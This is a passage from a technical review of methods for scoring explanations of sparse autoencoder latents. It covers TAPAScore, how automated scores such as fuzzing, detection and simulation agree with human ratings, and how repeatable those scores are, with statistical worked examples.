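A latent can match a label without responding to what the label describes. If most photographs of birds with webbed feet show water, a latent for water might match "webbed feet" quite well. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They changed a single attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed an object from a scene, then checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

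If the matched latents really respond to the attribute, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. The TAPAScore measures this:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in the fraction of images where at least one latent matched to the new attribute is on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the old attribute. If the new attribute's latents switch on in 60 percent of pairs and the old attribute's latents switch off in 50 percent, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1. The water latent contributes nothing because the water is the same in both images. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero.

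The label-matching score and the TAPAScore passed the test that the MonoSemanticity score failed. The label-matching score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

The two scores sometimes ranked the SAEs differently. For one type of SAE, the match with bird labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when labels could match groups of latents, and negative when they could match only one. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, because the latents in very large dictionaries may match the labels without responding to what the labels describe.

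This seems to contradict SAEBench, where average explanation scores generally rose with dictionary size. But the SAEBench dictionaries were for language models and had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while these were for vision models and had 128 to 4,096. The two studies also measured different things. A latent that fires only on spotted breasts in low light could be easy to explain, but it would match the label "spotted breast" poorly because it misses most photographs with that label.

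Using existing labels removes the need for new human judgements and avoids the problem of raters seeing patterns that aren't there. But as with intersection over union, a latent that responds to something nobody labelled, such as a bird's posture, will match no label, even if anyone looking at its images would recognize the pattern immediately.

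## How closely explanation scores follow human ratings

People and programs answer the same question in intruder detection and the forced-choice test, but they do different tasks when they evaluate explanations. A scorer uses a written explanation to predict activations, while a person usually rates how well the explanation fits or how clear the feature is. Several teams have therefore compared explanation scores with human judgements, and most report good agreement.

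Studies measure agreement between explanation scores and human ratings in different ways. Some count how often a person and a model give the same answer about the same passage, and some correlate the scores of individual features with people's ratings. Others compare averages for whole SAEs, or ask people whether a text written by a model is plausible. A scorer can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose people find the first six of ten features interpretable, and a scorer gives high scores to the last six. By either measure, 60 percent of the features are interpretable, but the scorer and the people agree on only two of the ten.

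### Scores for individual features

In 2023 Bills and colleagues asked people to rate and rank several explanations of the same neuron. People tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart. This supports using the score to choose between explanations of one neuron. It is weaker evidence that a neuron whose explanation scores 0.6 is easier to understand than one whose explanation scores 0.3, because people only compared explanations of the same neuron.

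Paulo and colleagues did compare scores across features. People read an explanation together with a passage and chose one of four ratings, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". They rated 81 explanations on 700 passages, with at least five passages for each explanation. Each feature's human score was the average of its ratings. The last column of the table estimates the chance that the automated and human scores put two randomly chosen features in the same order, assuming that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve.

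| Method | Spearman correlation with people | Pairs of features in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 61% |

Random guessing would get 50 percent of the pairs right. With only 81 features, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance, but the much lower figures for surprisal and embedding probably are not. Fuzzing scores also followed people's accuracy at intruder detection more closely than detection scores did. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores, which take much less compute, for quick experiments or for roughly separating good explanations from bad ones.

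The rating scale may favour fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues modelled it on the rubric of Templeton and colleagues, which covers only activating passages. If their raters also saw only such passages, they would have given "the word stop" full marks for the "don't stop" latent, and this explanation would usually score well on fuzzing too. It would correctly score lower on a detection test with many hard passages, which would reduce that test's correlation with the ratings.

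Random error in the ratings also limits how high any of these correlations can go. If $R_{\text{people}}$ and $R_{\text{score}}$ are the correlations that each measure would have with a repeat of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{people}} \times R_{\text{score}}}$$

Paulo and colleagues don't report how well their raters agreed with one another, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.69 and 1 is due to the scorer. For example, if two rounds of ratings correlated at 0.7 and two rounds of fuzzing at 0.9, even a scorer that measured exactly what people judge would reach only 0.79. The observed 0.69 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.87.

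#### Explanations written by people

Another way to compare people with the automated method is to have people write explanations and score them as usual. In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations scored worse than people's. By 2024, the difference had mostly disappeared. Paulo and colleagues had people explain 100 features. The table shows the median scores, with randomly assigned explanations for comparison.

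| Who wrote the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

People did clearly better only on simulation. The similar results on fuzzing and detection suggest that these scorers don't simply favour text written by a language model. But the medians could be equal even if people and models explained the same feature differently and each understood features that the other missed.

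### Answers about single passages

The highest published agreement comes from *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5-mini with three people recruited at a university. Each person studied 30 latents. For each one, they read passages with the activating words highlighted, summarized the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words, and then picked which of 15 new texts would activate the latent. GPT-5-mini had answered the same questions using explanations written by a language model. The comparison therefore covers both writing the explanations and using them to predict activations.

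On average, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as an annotator for 97.3 percent of the texts, but the average correlation was 0.74. Agreement can be much higher than correlation when most of the answers are "no". The next table gives an invented example in which a person and a model each answer 1,000 questions about whether a passage fits an explanation, and give different answers to 27 of them.

| | About 5% of passages fit | About a third of passages fit |
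|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 40 | 320 |
| Both say "no" | 933 | 653 |
| Only the person says "yes" | 13 | 13 |
| Only the model says "yes" | 14 | 14 |
| Match rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Match rate if the model always said "no" | 94.7% | 66.7% |

In the left column, a model that ignored the explanation and always answered "no" would match the person almost as often as the real model does. The 27 disagreements are also a lot compared with the 53 passages that the person marked "yes". A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of "yes" answers, which Jin and colleagues don't report.

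But their two figures probably didn't arise this way. In the one test they print, about round and circular shapes, 5 of the 15 texts fit the explanation. If that is typical, their data look more like the right column, and the correlation between single answers would be above 0.9. Their 0.74 is instead a correlation between interpretability scores. A latent's score is the share of its 15 texts that the judge got right, so each annotator's correlation apparently comes from 30 pairs of scores.

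The same disagreements lower the correlation between two sets of scores more when the scores are close together. Suppose GPT-5-mini gets 14 of 15 texts right on ten latents, 13 on another ten and 12 on the last ten. An annotator gives a different answer on one text for each of 12 latents, which raises the score on two latents in each group and lowers it on two others. The answers match on 438 of 450 texts, or 97.3 percent, but the correlation between the scores is 0.79. If GPT-5-mini had instead got 14, 10 and 6 texts right on the three groups, the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.98. Scores in the actual study were probably close together, because GPT-5-mini averaged about 0.92 on the two kinds of SAE from which the 30 latents came.

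That average also allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes people and the model shared. If GPT-5-mini also got about 8 percent of the answers wrong on the 30 latents, and its answers differed from people's on only 2.7 percent, then people must have made at least about two-thirds of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes probably come from the latent or the examples. If a latent sometimes fires for reasons that its examples don't show, nobody could predict those firings from the examples. This overlap is a better argument for using GPT-5-mini in place of people than the match rate itself, although it depends on the 30 latents being as hard as the rest.

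The questions may also have been easy. In the printed test, most of the texts that don't fit the explanation have nothing to do with shapes. One is about Facebook and another about traders, and almost any reader would reject both. A harder one mentions "the eleventh round" of a sports competition. More texts like that would show whether people and the model agree on borderline cases.

### Averages for whole SAEs

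Many researchers use explanation scores to show that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another. This comparison requires accurate averages, but the scorer can be wrong about many individual latents.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used both human and automated measures to compare their JumpReLU SAE with gated and TopK SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token.

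In the human study, five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs across three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. For each latent, they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was mostly monosemantic (responding to one thing). In the automated study, the language model Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and simulated their activations.

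People gave similar ratings to all three kinds of SAE. Average simulation scores were also similar, with a small improvement from gated to JumpReLU SAEs. The human study had 135 ratings for each kind of SAE, which was too few to test that improvement. A study would need about 375 ratings for each kind to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 10 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers, and many more to confirm a small gap.

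Two measures that both show no difference could both be too insensitive to detect one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested their scorer for this by running it on an SAE with random weights, which scored much lower than trained SAEs but still clearly above zero. They describe no such check for the human raters. The scorer also had an advantage, because it predicted activations on the same passages that Gemini Flash used to write the explanations.

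The researchers didn't compare the two measures latent by latent, so they could have gotten the same averages even if Gemini Flash gave its highest scores to latents that people couldn't understand.

#### When only one SAE gets a human check

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, developed RouteSAE, an SAE that chooses which of the model's layers to read from for each token. GPT-4o rated 100 latents from each of several kinds of SAE on a scale of 1 to 5. RouteSAE averaged above 4.4 at every setting, while the average for TopK SAEs fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active latents grew.

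To validate GPT-4o's ratings, Shi and colleagues had people judge the same 100 RouteSAE latents from the same examples and with the same instructions. Both sorted the latents into low-level ones (such as those for a particular word), high-level ones (such as those for a sentence pattern) and ones they couldn't make sense of. Shi and colleagues report that people and GPT-4o put nearly identical shares of the latents in each category, and that most of their scores differed by less than 2 points.

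Neither result shows that people and GPT-4o agreed about particular latents. If both put 60 percent of the latents in one category, 30 percent in another and 10 percent in the third, but chose them at random, the shares would be identical and the two would agree on only 46 percent of the latents. Similarly, two judges who chose at random between scores of 4 and 5 would never differ by more than 1 point, but their scores would have no correlation. A correlation, or a table of the two sets of ratings side by side, would have shown whether people and GPT-4o agreed.

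The check also covered only RouteSAE. GPT-4o's scores can show that RouteSAE is more interpretable than the other SAEs only if GPT-4o applies the same standard to every kind. If it scored RouteSAE's latents half a point higher than people would, but not the others' latents, that would account for most of the difference. People would have had to rate latents from at least two kinds of SAE to detect this.

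The researchers had also removed many of the difficult latents by keeping only activations above a threshold and dropping any latent with fewer than four passages left. Raising the threshold increased GPT-4o's scores. The result therefore applies to latents with several strong examples, and GPT-4o might agree less with people on the rest.

#### Rankings that two models agree on

When Jin and colleagues repeated their ranking of five kinds of SAE with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, the order stayed the same. The two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the kind of SAE. Most of these correlations are higher than those between GPT-5-mini and the annotators, although the two comparisons used different samples.

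The top three kinds of SAE were very close, with average scores of 0.924, 0.921 and 0.920 from GPT-5-mini. When Jin and colleagues trained four of the five kinds five times each from different random starting points, the averages all fell between 0.929 and 0.932, with reported variation of up to 0.012. Two models can therefore produce the same ranking even when retraining the SAEs would change it. Human raters would have had the same problem, since no judge can find a stable order among equally good SAEs.

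### Whether a text is plausible

Language models also judge texts that are harder to test than a prediction. In *From Input to Output*, an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments) writes three texts about each latent, describing what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, one latent fires on text about tourism, and turning it up makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The third text, called the functional interpretation, explains that the latent links tourism to specific places. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which writes the texts, also scores this connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

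Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated how plausible the functional interpretation was for 40 latents, without seeing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores or each other's ratings. The table compares their ratings with the model's scores. Because a model may favour its own texts, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored latents from a larger set of 250. The last row compares the two models' scores.

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Same decision on pass or fail |
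|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 0.865 | 92.5% |
| Model and researcher 1 | 0.809 | 95.0% |
| Model and researcher 2 | 0.777 | 92.5% |
| The two models | 0.649 | 80.4% |

The agreement between the two researchers is a benchmark for the other figures. The model matched each researcher nearly as well as they matched each other, which is about as well as it could be expected to do. Chance does not explain the near-unanimous pass and fail decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.826 for the two researchers. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57 percent of the latents.

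This design shows that the model and the researchers interpret the same evidence in the same way, but not that their interpretation is right. Someone can find the link between tourism and Malibu convincing without knowing whether the latent affects what the model normally writes about holidays, because the researchers measured its effect by turning it up artificially.

The agent's other two texts are tested more directly. For the description of what activates a latent, a language model writes prompts that should activate it and similar ones that shouldn't, and the researchers run the prompts to see which ones do. The description of the latent's effect is scored on how well it covers the tokens that become more likely, with a penalty for including tokens that become less likely. People aren't needed to decide whether a prompt activated a latent, but they could still check whether the prompts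 were fair examples of the description.

The researchers also agreed less with each other when they labelled the relation between each latent's input and its effect as the same concept, two related concepts or no clear connection. They agreed on only 28 of 40 latents, with a kappa of 0.576. A main finding of the paper is that 70.7 percent of 215 latents have an effect that differs in meaning from their input. That finding depends on these labels, which a language model assigned with the researchers' review. Evidence that the model judges plausibility as people do does not show that it assigns these labels reliably.

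### Small samples, selected features and expert raters

Most of these studies asked people about fewer than 100 features, which leaves a wide margin of error around each correlation.

| Study | Features | Correlation with people | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing | 81 | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Jin and colleagues, average annotator | 30 | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
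| *From Input to Output*, researcher 1 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The ranges overlap too much for the rising figures to be evidence that newer language models follow human judgement better than older ones. Even with larger samples, the three studies would be hard to compare, because people rated the fit of an explanation in one, predicted activations in another and judged the plausibility of a text in the third.

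The choice of features can change a correlation without any change in the judges. In *From Input to Output*, the 40 latents were a deliberate mixture of low, middle and high scores. In the full set of 250, most latents had passed every test by the time the agent had finished revising its texts, so their scores were closer together. If the scores in one sample are $u$ times as spread out as in another, and the judges make errors of the same size in both, a correlation of $r$ in the narrower sample becomes

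$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

in the wider one. With scores 1.6 times as spread out, a correlation of 0.65 would rise to 0.81. That is about the difference between the two models' agreement with each other and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the researchers. The mixture may therefore explain why the model seemed to agree with people better than with another model, although GPT-5.6 Sol could also simply judge differently.

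Deliberately mixing clear and unclear features is a good way to test whether a scorer can tell them apart. But most features in a typical set have similar scores, so the correlation there is likely to be lower than the published one.

How closely scores follow human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Researchers who work on SAEs have read thousands of activating passages, and they often agree with the people who write the scorer's instructions about what makes a good explanation. Hiding the scores from these researchers, as in *From Input to Output*, prevents the scores from influencing their ratings, but it can't remove those shared ideas. People without this background might find some of the same explanations vague or hard to follow.

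Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people on campus, whose English they describe as high-school level. This may have put the annotators at a disadvantage on latents that depend on fine distinctions in English text. The three annotators each agreed with GPT-5-mini on between 96.7 and 97.8 percent of texts, but the correlations were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. With only one annotator, the study could have reported any of these three correlations.

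## How repeatable the scores and the ratings are

An automated score and a human rating can disagree about a feature even if both measure the same thing, because neither is perfectly repeatable. Correlations between the two therefore reflect both random error and real differences between the measures. To separate these, researchers need to know how much each measure varies when repeated.

### Luck in short tests

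Many of these scores are the share of questions that a judge gets right, so they depend on which questions happen to come up. If a judge's true accuracy on a feature is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the typical error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is why a person's score from 15 intruder-detection trials has an error of about 0.12. With 100 trials, the error falls to about 0.05.

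Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out upper limits on the error of several statistics that researchers use to match neurons in vision models with concepts. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the errors stay below

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

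where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. Suppose one image in 1,000 does, and the test uses 10,000 images. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 0.014 for accuracy and 0.43 for AUROC, because only about 10 images contain the concept. Typical errors are smaller than these limits. Accuracy is easier to estimate here, but it is also less useful, since a neuron that never fires would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

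### The intraclass correlation

If each feature has several scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) shows how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is how much features differ from one another, and the second is how much a single feature's scores differ between repeats. An ICC of 1 means that every repeat gives a feature the same score. An ICC of 0 means that knowing a feature's score doesn't help predict its next one. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

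The ICC depends on how much the features' true scores vary as well as on the test's random error. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same test has an ICC of 0.2.

### Repeating the automated scores

At ETH Zürich, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the repeatability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, with 100 to 267 latents in each test. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

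- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** the explainer saw a new random sample of 10 texts from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly. Each latent had five draws.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation from the same texts.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, then scored all four versions on the same texts.

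The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

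Detection scores changed little with a different explainer, and rewording the explanation had little effect on either detection or simulation. But these tests reused the same texts, so they don't measure how much the scores vary with the choice of texts. When different texts were sampled, no score had an ICC above 0.35, and the ICCs for simulation and purity were close to zero.

A low ICC across corpora isn't necessarily a fault. A latent that responds to code comments may have nothing to respond to in Wikipedia, so its score should change. This can't fully explain the low ICC, though, because scores also changed between the Pile and the cleaned web pages, which are both general text.

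In all five draws for one Pythia latent, Gemini Flash gave almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanations differed too little to account for a range that wide, so most of it must come from the texts used for scoring. Similar explanations from two runs therefore don't guarantee similar scores.

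#### A shift that affected every latent

Random errors in the scores of individual latents should mostly cancel out in an average. If each score has a random error of 0.3, the average over 240 latents has an error of only 0.02. The average simulation scores changed far more than that from draw to draw.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
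| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The two models' averages rise and fall together even though their latents differ, and purity has a similar pattern. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all latents in the same way. The program may have used the same random numbers for every latent, so that a given draw always picked texts with the same ranks in the same order. If so, the pattern comes from how this experiment was run and is not a general property of simulation scoring.

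The one-way ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts such a shift as random error. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise simulation's ICC only to about 0.1 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, so the ranking of the latents was unstable too.

The study's form of simulation may also be noisier than the original, because under its published prompt the scorer gives one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict every token. A correlation based on 20 numbers has a typical error of about 0.2 when the true value is 0.2. Within a single draw, the standard deviation of scores across latents was 0.21 to 0.35, so much of the apparent difference between latents could be chance.

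#### Which latents come out on top

Researchers often pick the highest-scoring latents for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues checked whether the same latents ranked highest each time. They measured the overlap between two top-ten lists by dividing the number of latents on both lists by the number on either list. Two lists that share five latents have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents would have an overlap of about 0.02, and the study reports the observed overlap as a multiple of that value.

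After the explanations for Pythia were reworded, the top-ten lists for detection still shared about nine latents, 43 times the number expected by chance. The lists for simulation shared about seven and those for fuzzing about three. With a different draw, the simulation lists shared less than one latent on average, no better than chance.

A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers on Pythia, but the two explainers' top tens shared only about one latent. This may be because the scores were so close together. Their standard deviation was about 0.05, which is how much one answer changes the score on a test of 20 texts, so many latents probably had nearly equal scores.

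### Steady averages and unstable features

Van der Ben and colleagues warn that a steady average can hide unstable scores. If one latent scores 0.9 and another 0.1, and they swap scores the next time, the average is 0.5 both times. Similarly, the average fuzzing score on Pythia stayed between 0.563 and 0.567 for all four wordings of the explanations, even though most of the top ten changed. Fuzzing could therefore be repeatable enough for someone who needs only an average for a whole SAE, but not for deciding which latents to trust.

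The average score can also change while the order of the latents stays fairly similar. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used a commercial model called Jev to simulate 49 latents of GPT-2 small on two sets of texts. One set came from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, which cuts its examples so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. The other had longer passages cut at random positions. The average score was 0.478 on the first set and 0.331 on the second, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower on the second. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. Chen estimated from split halves of each set that random error alone would limit this correlation to about 0.9.

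Jev was much less consistent at choosing between explanations of the same latent. When Chen split the texts for each latent into halves, the two halves gave different best explanations for 25 to 31 percent of latents. Scores for two explanations of the same latent are often closer together than scores for two different latents, so the same amount of random error is more likely to change which one ranks higher. Ten passages per latent were enough to sort latents roughly but not to pick the best explanation reliably.

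### Whether architecture matters less than procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared a standard SAE with a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents per token, and a Matryoshka SAE, whose smaller inner dictionaries must also reconstruct the activations. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the kind of SAE and how much from the corpus, draw, explainer and wording.

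The kind of SAE accounted for 3 percent or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15 percent in the eighth, detection on Apertus. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 percent and the corpus for 38 percent. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 59 percent for the draw, but the conclusion is the same.

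This comparison probably understates the effect of architecture. The average simulation score on Pythia varied about as much across the three SAEs (0.60 to 0.76) as across the four corpora (0.57 to 0.71). The corpus's much larger share apparently includes changes in individual latents' scores that cancel out in the averages. The researchers could not measure such changes between SAEs, because different SAEs have different latents.

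Their result is a strong reason not to compare scores from two papers that used different texts or explainers. It is a weaker reason not to compare SAEs within one study, where the researcher can use the same procedure for all of them and any shift shared by all the scores would cancel out. But the choice of score can still change which SAE does best: on Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest average simulation score but the highest average detection score.

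The study recommends repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference. It suggests treating an ICC below 0.5, or a top-ten overlap less than twice the chance level, as a warning. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model, so a single score for one latent is weak evidence, at least with tests this short.

### Repeating the human judgements

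The correlation of 0.87 between the two judges in Paulo and Belrose's study is surprisingly high for only three to five trials per latent. The spread of scores in their main experiment suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3. In that case, if each judge had answered a separate set of four questions per latent, their scores would be expected to correlate at about 0.7. The judges may have answered the same questions, so that a hard question lowered both scores. The 0.87 would then measure how well two people agree on the same material, and would leave out the variation that comes from which questions are chosen. The paraphrase test leaves out the same variation.

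With 10 to 20 trials per latent, a similar estimate suggests that the scores in the main experiment were quite reliable. The average random error would be about 0.1, so

$$R = 1 - \frac{0.1^2}{0.3^2} \approx 0.89$$

Here $R$ is the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error.

Ratings can be much less repeatable than answers to a test, but they aren't always. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated interpretations on a five-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5 percent of the interpretations. Their weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.84. However, the set deliberately mixed good and bad interpretations, which made it easier for them to agree.

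Agreement was far lower in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where nine evaluators rated a system on seven qualities such as correctness and usefulness. The system was built on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The average ICC for a single rater was 0.066. The paper attributes this to evaluators with different levels of expertise applying different standards, and notes that 78.4 percent of ratings were within one point of each other.

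That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Two people picking at random from three neighbouring scores, such as 3, 4 and 5, would be within one point of each other 78 percent of the time and match exactly 33 percent of the time. The evaluators matched exactly 32 percent of the time. The ICC could also be low because the items were all about equally good, which would leave few differences for the evaluators to agree on.

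Averaging several raters helps. If one rater has a reliability of $R$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

For nine raters with a reliability of 0.066, the formula gives 0.39, close to the 0.377 that the paper reports. Reaching 0.75 would take more than 40 such raters. Because combining ratings makes them more reliable, studies that use crowd workers show each image to several people. In two tests, crowd workers got 13 to 23 percent of image labels wrong. The formula also works for test questions, where $k$ is how many times longer the test becomes.

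### What random error does to a correlation

Random error makes scores more spread out without making two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a measure has a reliability of $R$, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{R}$ times as large as it would be without error. A correlation divides by both standard deviations, so random error multiplies it by $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reliabilities. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it is the same effect that limits how closely fuzzing scores can follow people's ratings. Paulo and Belrose's data allow a rough estimate of its size. The two people correlated at 0.87, and the two language models that agreed most closely correlated at 0.90. Using these as the reliabilities of a human judge and a machine judge gives

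$$\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.90} \approx 0.885$$

A person and a language model would therefore correlate at about 0.885 even if they were measuring the same thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with people was 0.83, or about 0.94 after correcting for random error. Most of the gap between 0.83 and 1 could be random error.

The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. With 40 latents, the correlation between the two people could plausibly be between 0.77 and 0.93. At the low end, Claude would already be at the ceiling, and at the high end its true correlation with people would be 0.91. Agreement between two judges also only approximates how well one judge would agree with a repeat of the test. It understates each judge's reliability if the judges have different opinions, and can overstate it if they answer the same questions.

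### Why fuzzing looks good in one study and bad in another

In the ETH Zürich study, fuzzing scores were less consistent than detection scores when the wording of the explanation changed, with an ICC of about 0.25 compared with 0.82 or more. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. However, Paulo and Belrose found that fuzzing scores correlated with people's intruder accuracy at 0.77 and detection scores at 0.48. It seems odd that the less repeatable measure agrees better with human judgement.

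The fuzzing scores must have been noisier in one study than in the other. If people's scores had a reliability of 0.87, fuzzing would need a reliability of at least 0.68 to correlate with them at 0.77. If fuzzing's reliability were 0.25, the correlation could be at most about 0.47.

The most likely reason for the difference is that fuzzing did little better than guessing in the ETH Zürich study. Its average was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, and guessing scores 0.5. The scores in the paper's examples are all 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60. If nearly every latent scores about the same, there are few real differences for a repeat to reproduce, and one changed answer can move a latent from the bottom of the list to the top. The ICC would then be low even if rewording an explanation changed very few answers.

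A weak scorer probably isn't the main cause. Chen recalculated 500 Neuronpedia fuzzing runs scored by a version of Gemini Flash and found an average balanced accuracy of 0.86. However, those runs used different texts and marked tokens differently. Neuronpedia's marks contain clues that could reveal the answer without the explanation, though Chen found no clear sign that the scorers used the most obvious one. Tests called fuzzing can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

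Test length also affects repeatability. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per latent, while the ETH Zürich fuzzing scores change in steps of 0.05, as they would on a test of 20 texts. Fuzzing had an ICC of 0.35 across draws on Pythia. By the formula for longer tests, five times as many texts would raise this to about 0.73, high enough to allow a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings. The same calculation gives only 0.49 on Apertus, so a longer test alone may not be enough when scores are this close to guessing.

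Detection's advantage also depends on whether the texts change. Its ICC across draws of texts was lower than fuzzing's on both models, at 0.18 and 0.07. It did better when the texts stayed the same and the explainer or the wording changed.

Random error can't easily explain detection's low correlation with people either. If detection measured what people judge as well as fuzzing does, its reliability would have to be about 0.35 to produce a correlation of 0.48, which seems low for a test with 100 prompts per latent. Detection more likely measures something slightly different, and does so repeatably, perhaps because its scorer doesn't see highlighted tokens, as people in the intruder test do.

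## Features and explanations that people understand but scorers mark down

In a comparison that Parkhamchuk and Payne published on LessWrong in 2026, interpretability researchers wrote explanations for 27 latents, and an automated method's explanations scored higher on 26 of them. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider the researchers' explanations better. Random error is unlikely to account for this result, because it should help a person's explanation about as often as it hurts it.

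### Experts against two automated methods

The latents came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One of the automated methods was Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for writing explanations from activating passages and scoring those explanations.

The other was an agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to work more like a researcher. It could look up a latent's activating passages and the tokens it promotes, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the latent, and revise its explanation. This cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, thousands of times the $0.0002 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for a model to write one explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the explanations for both automated methods and scored all three sets.

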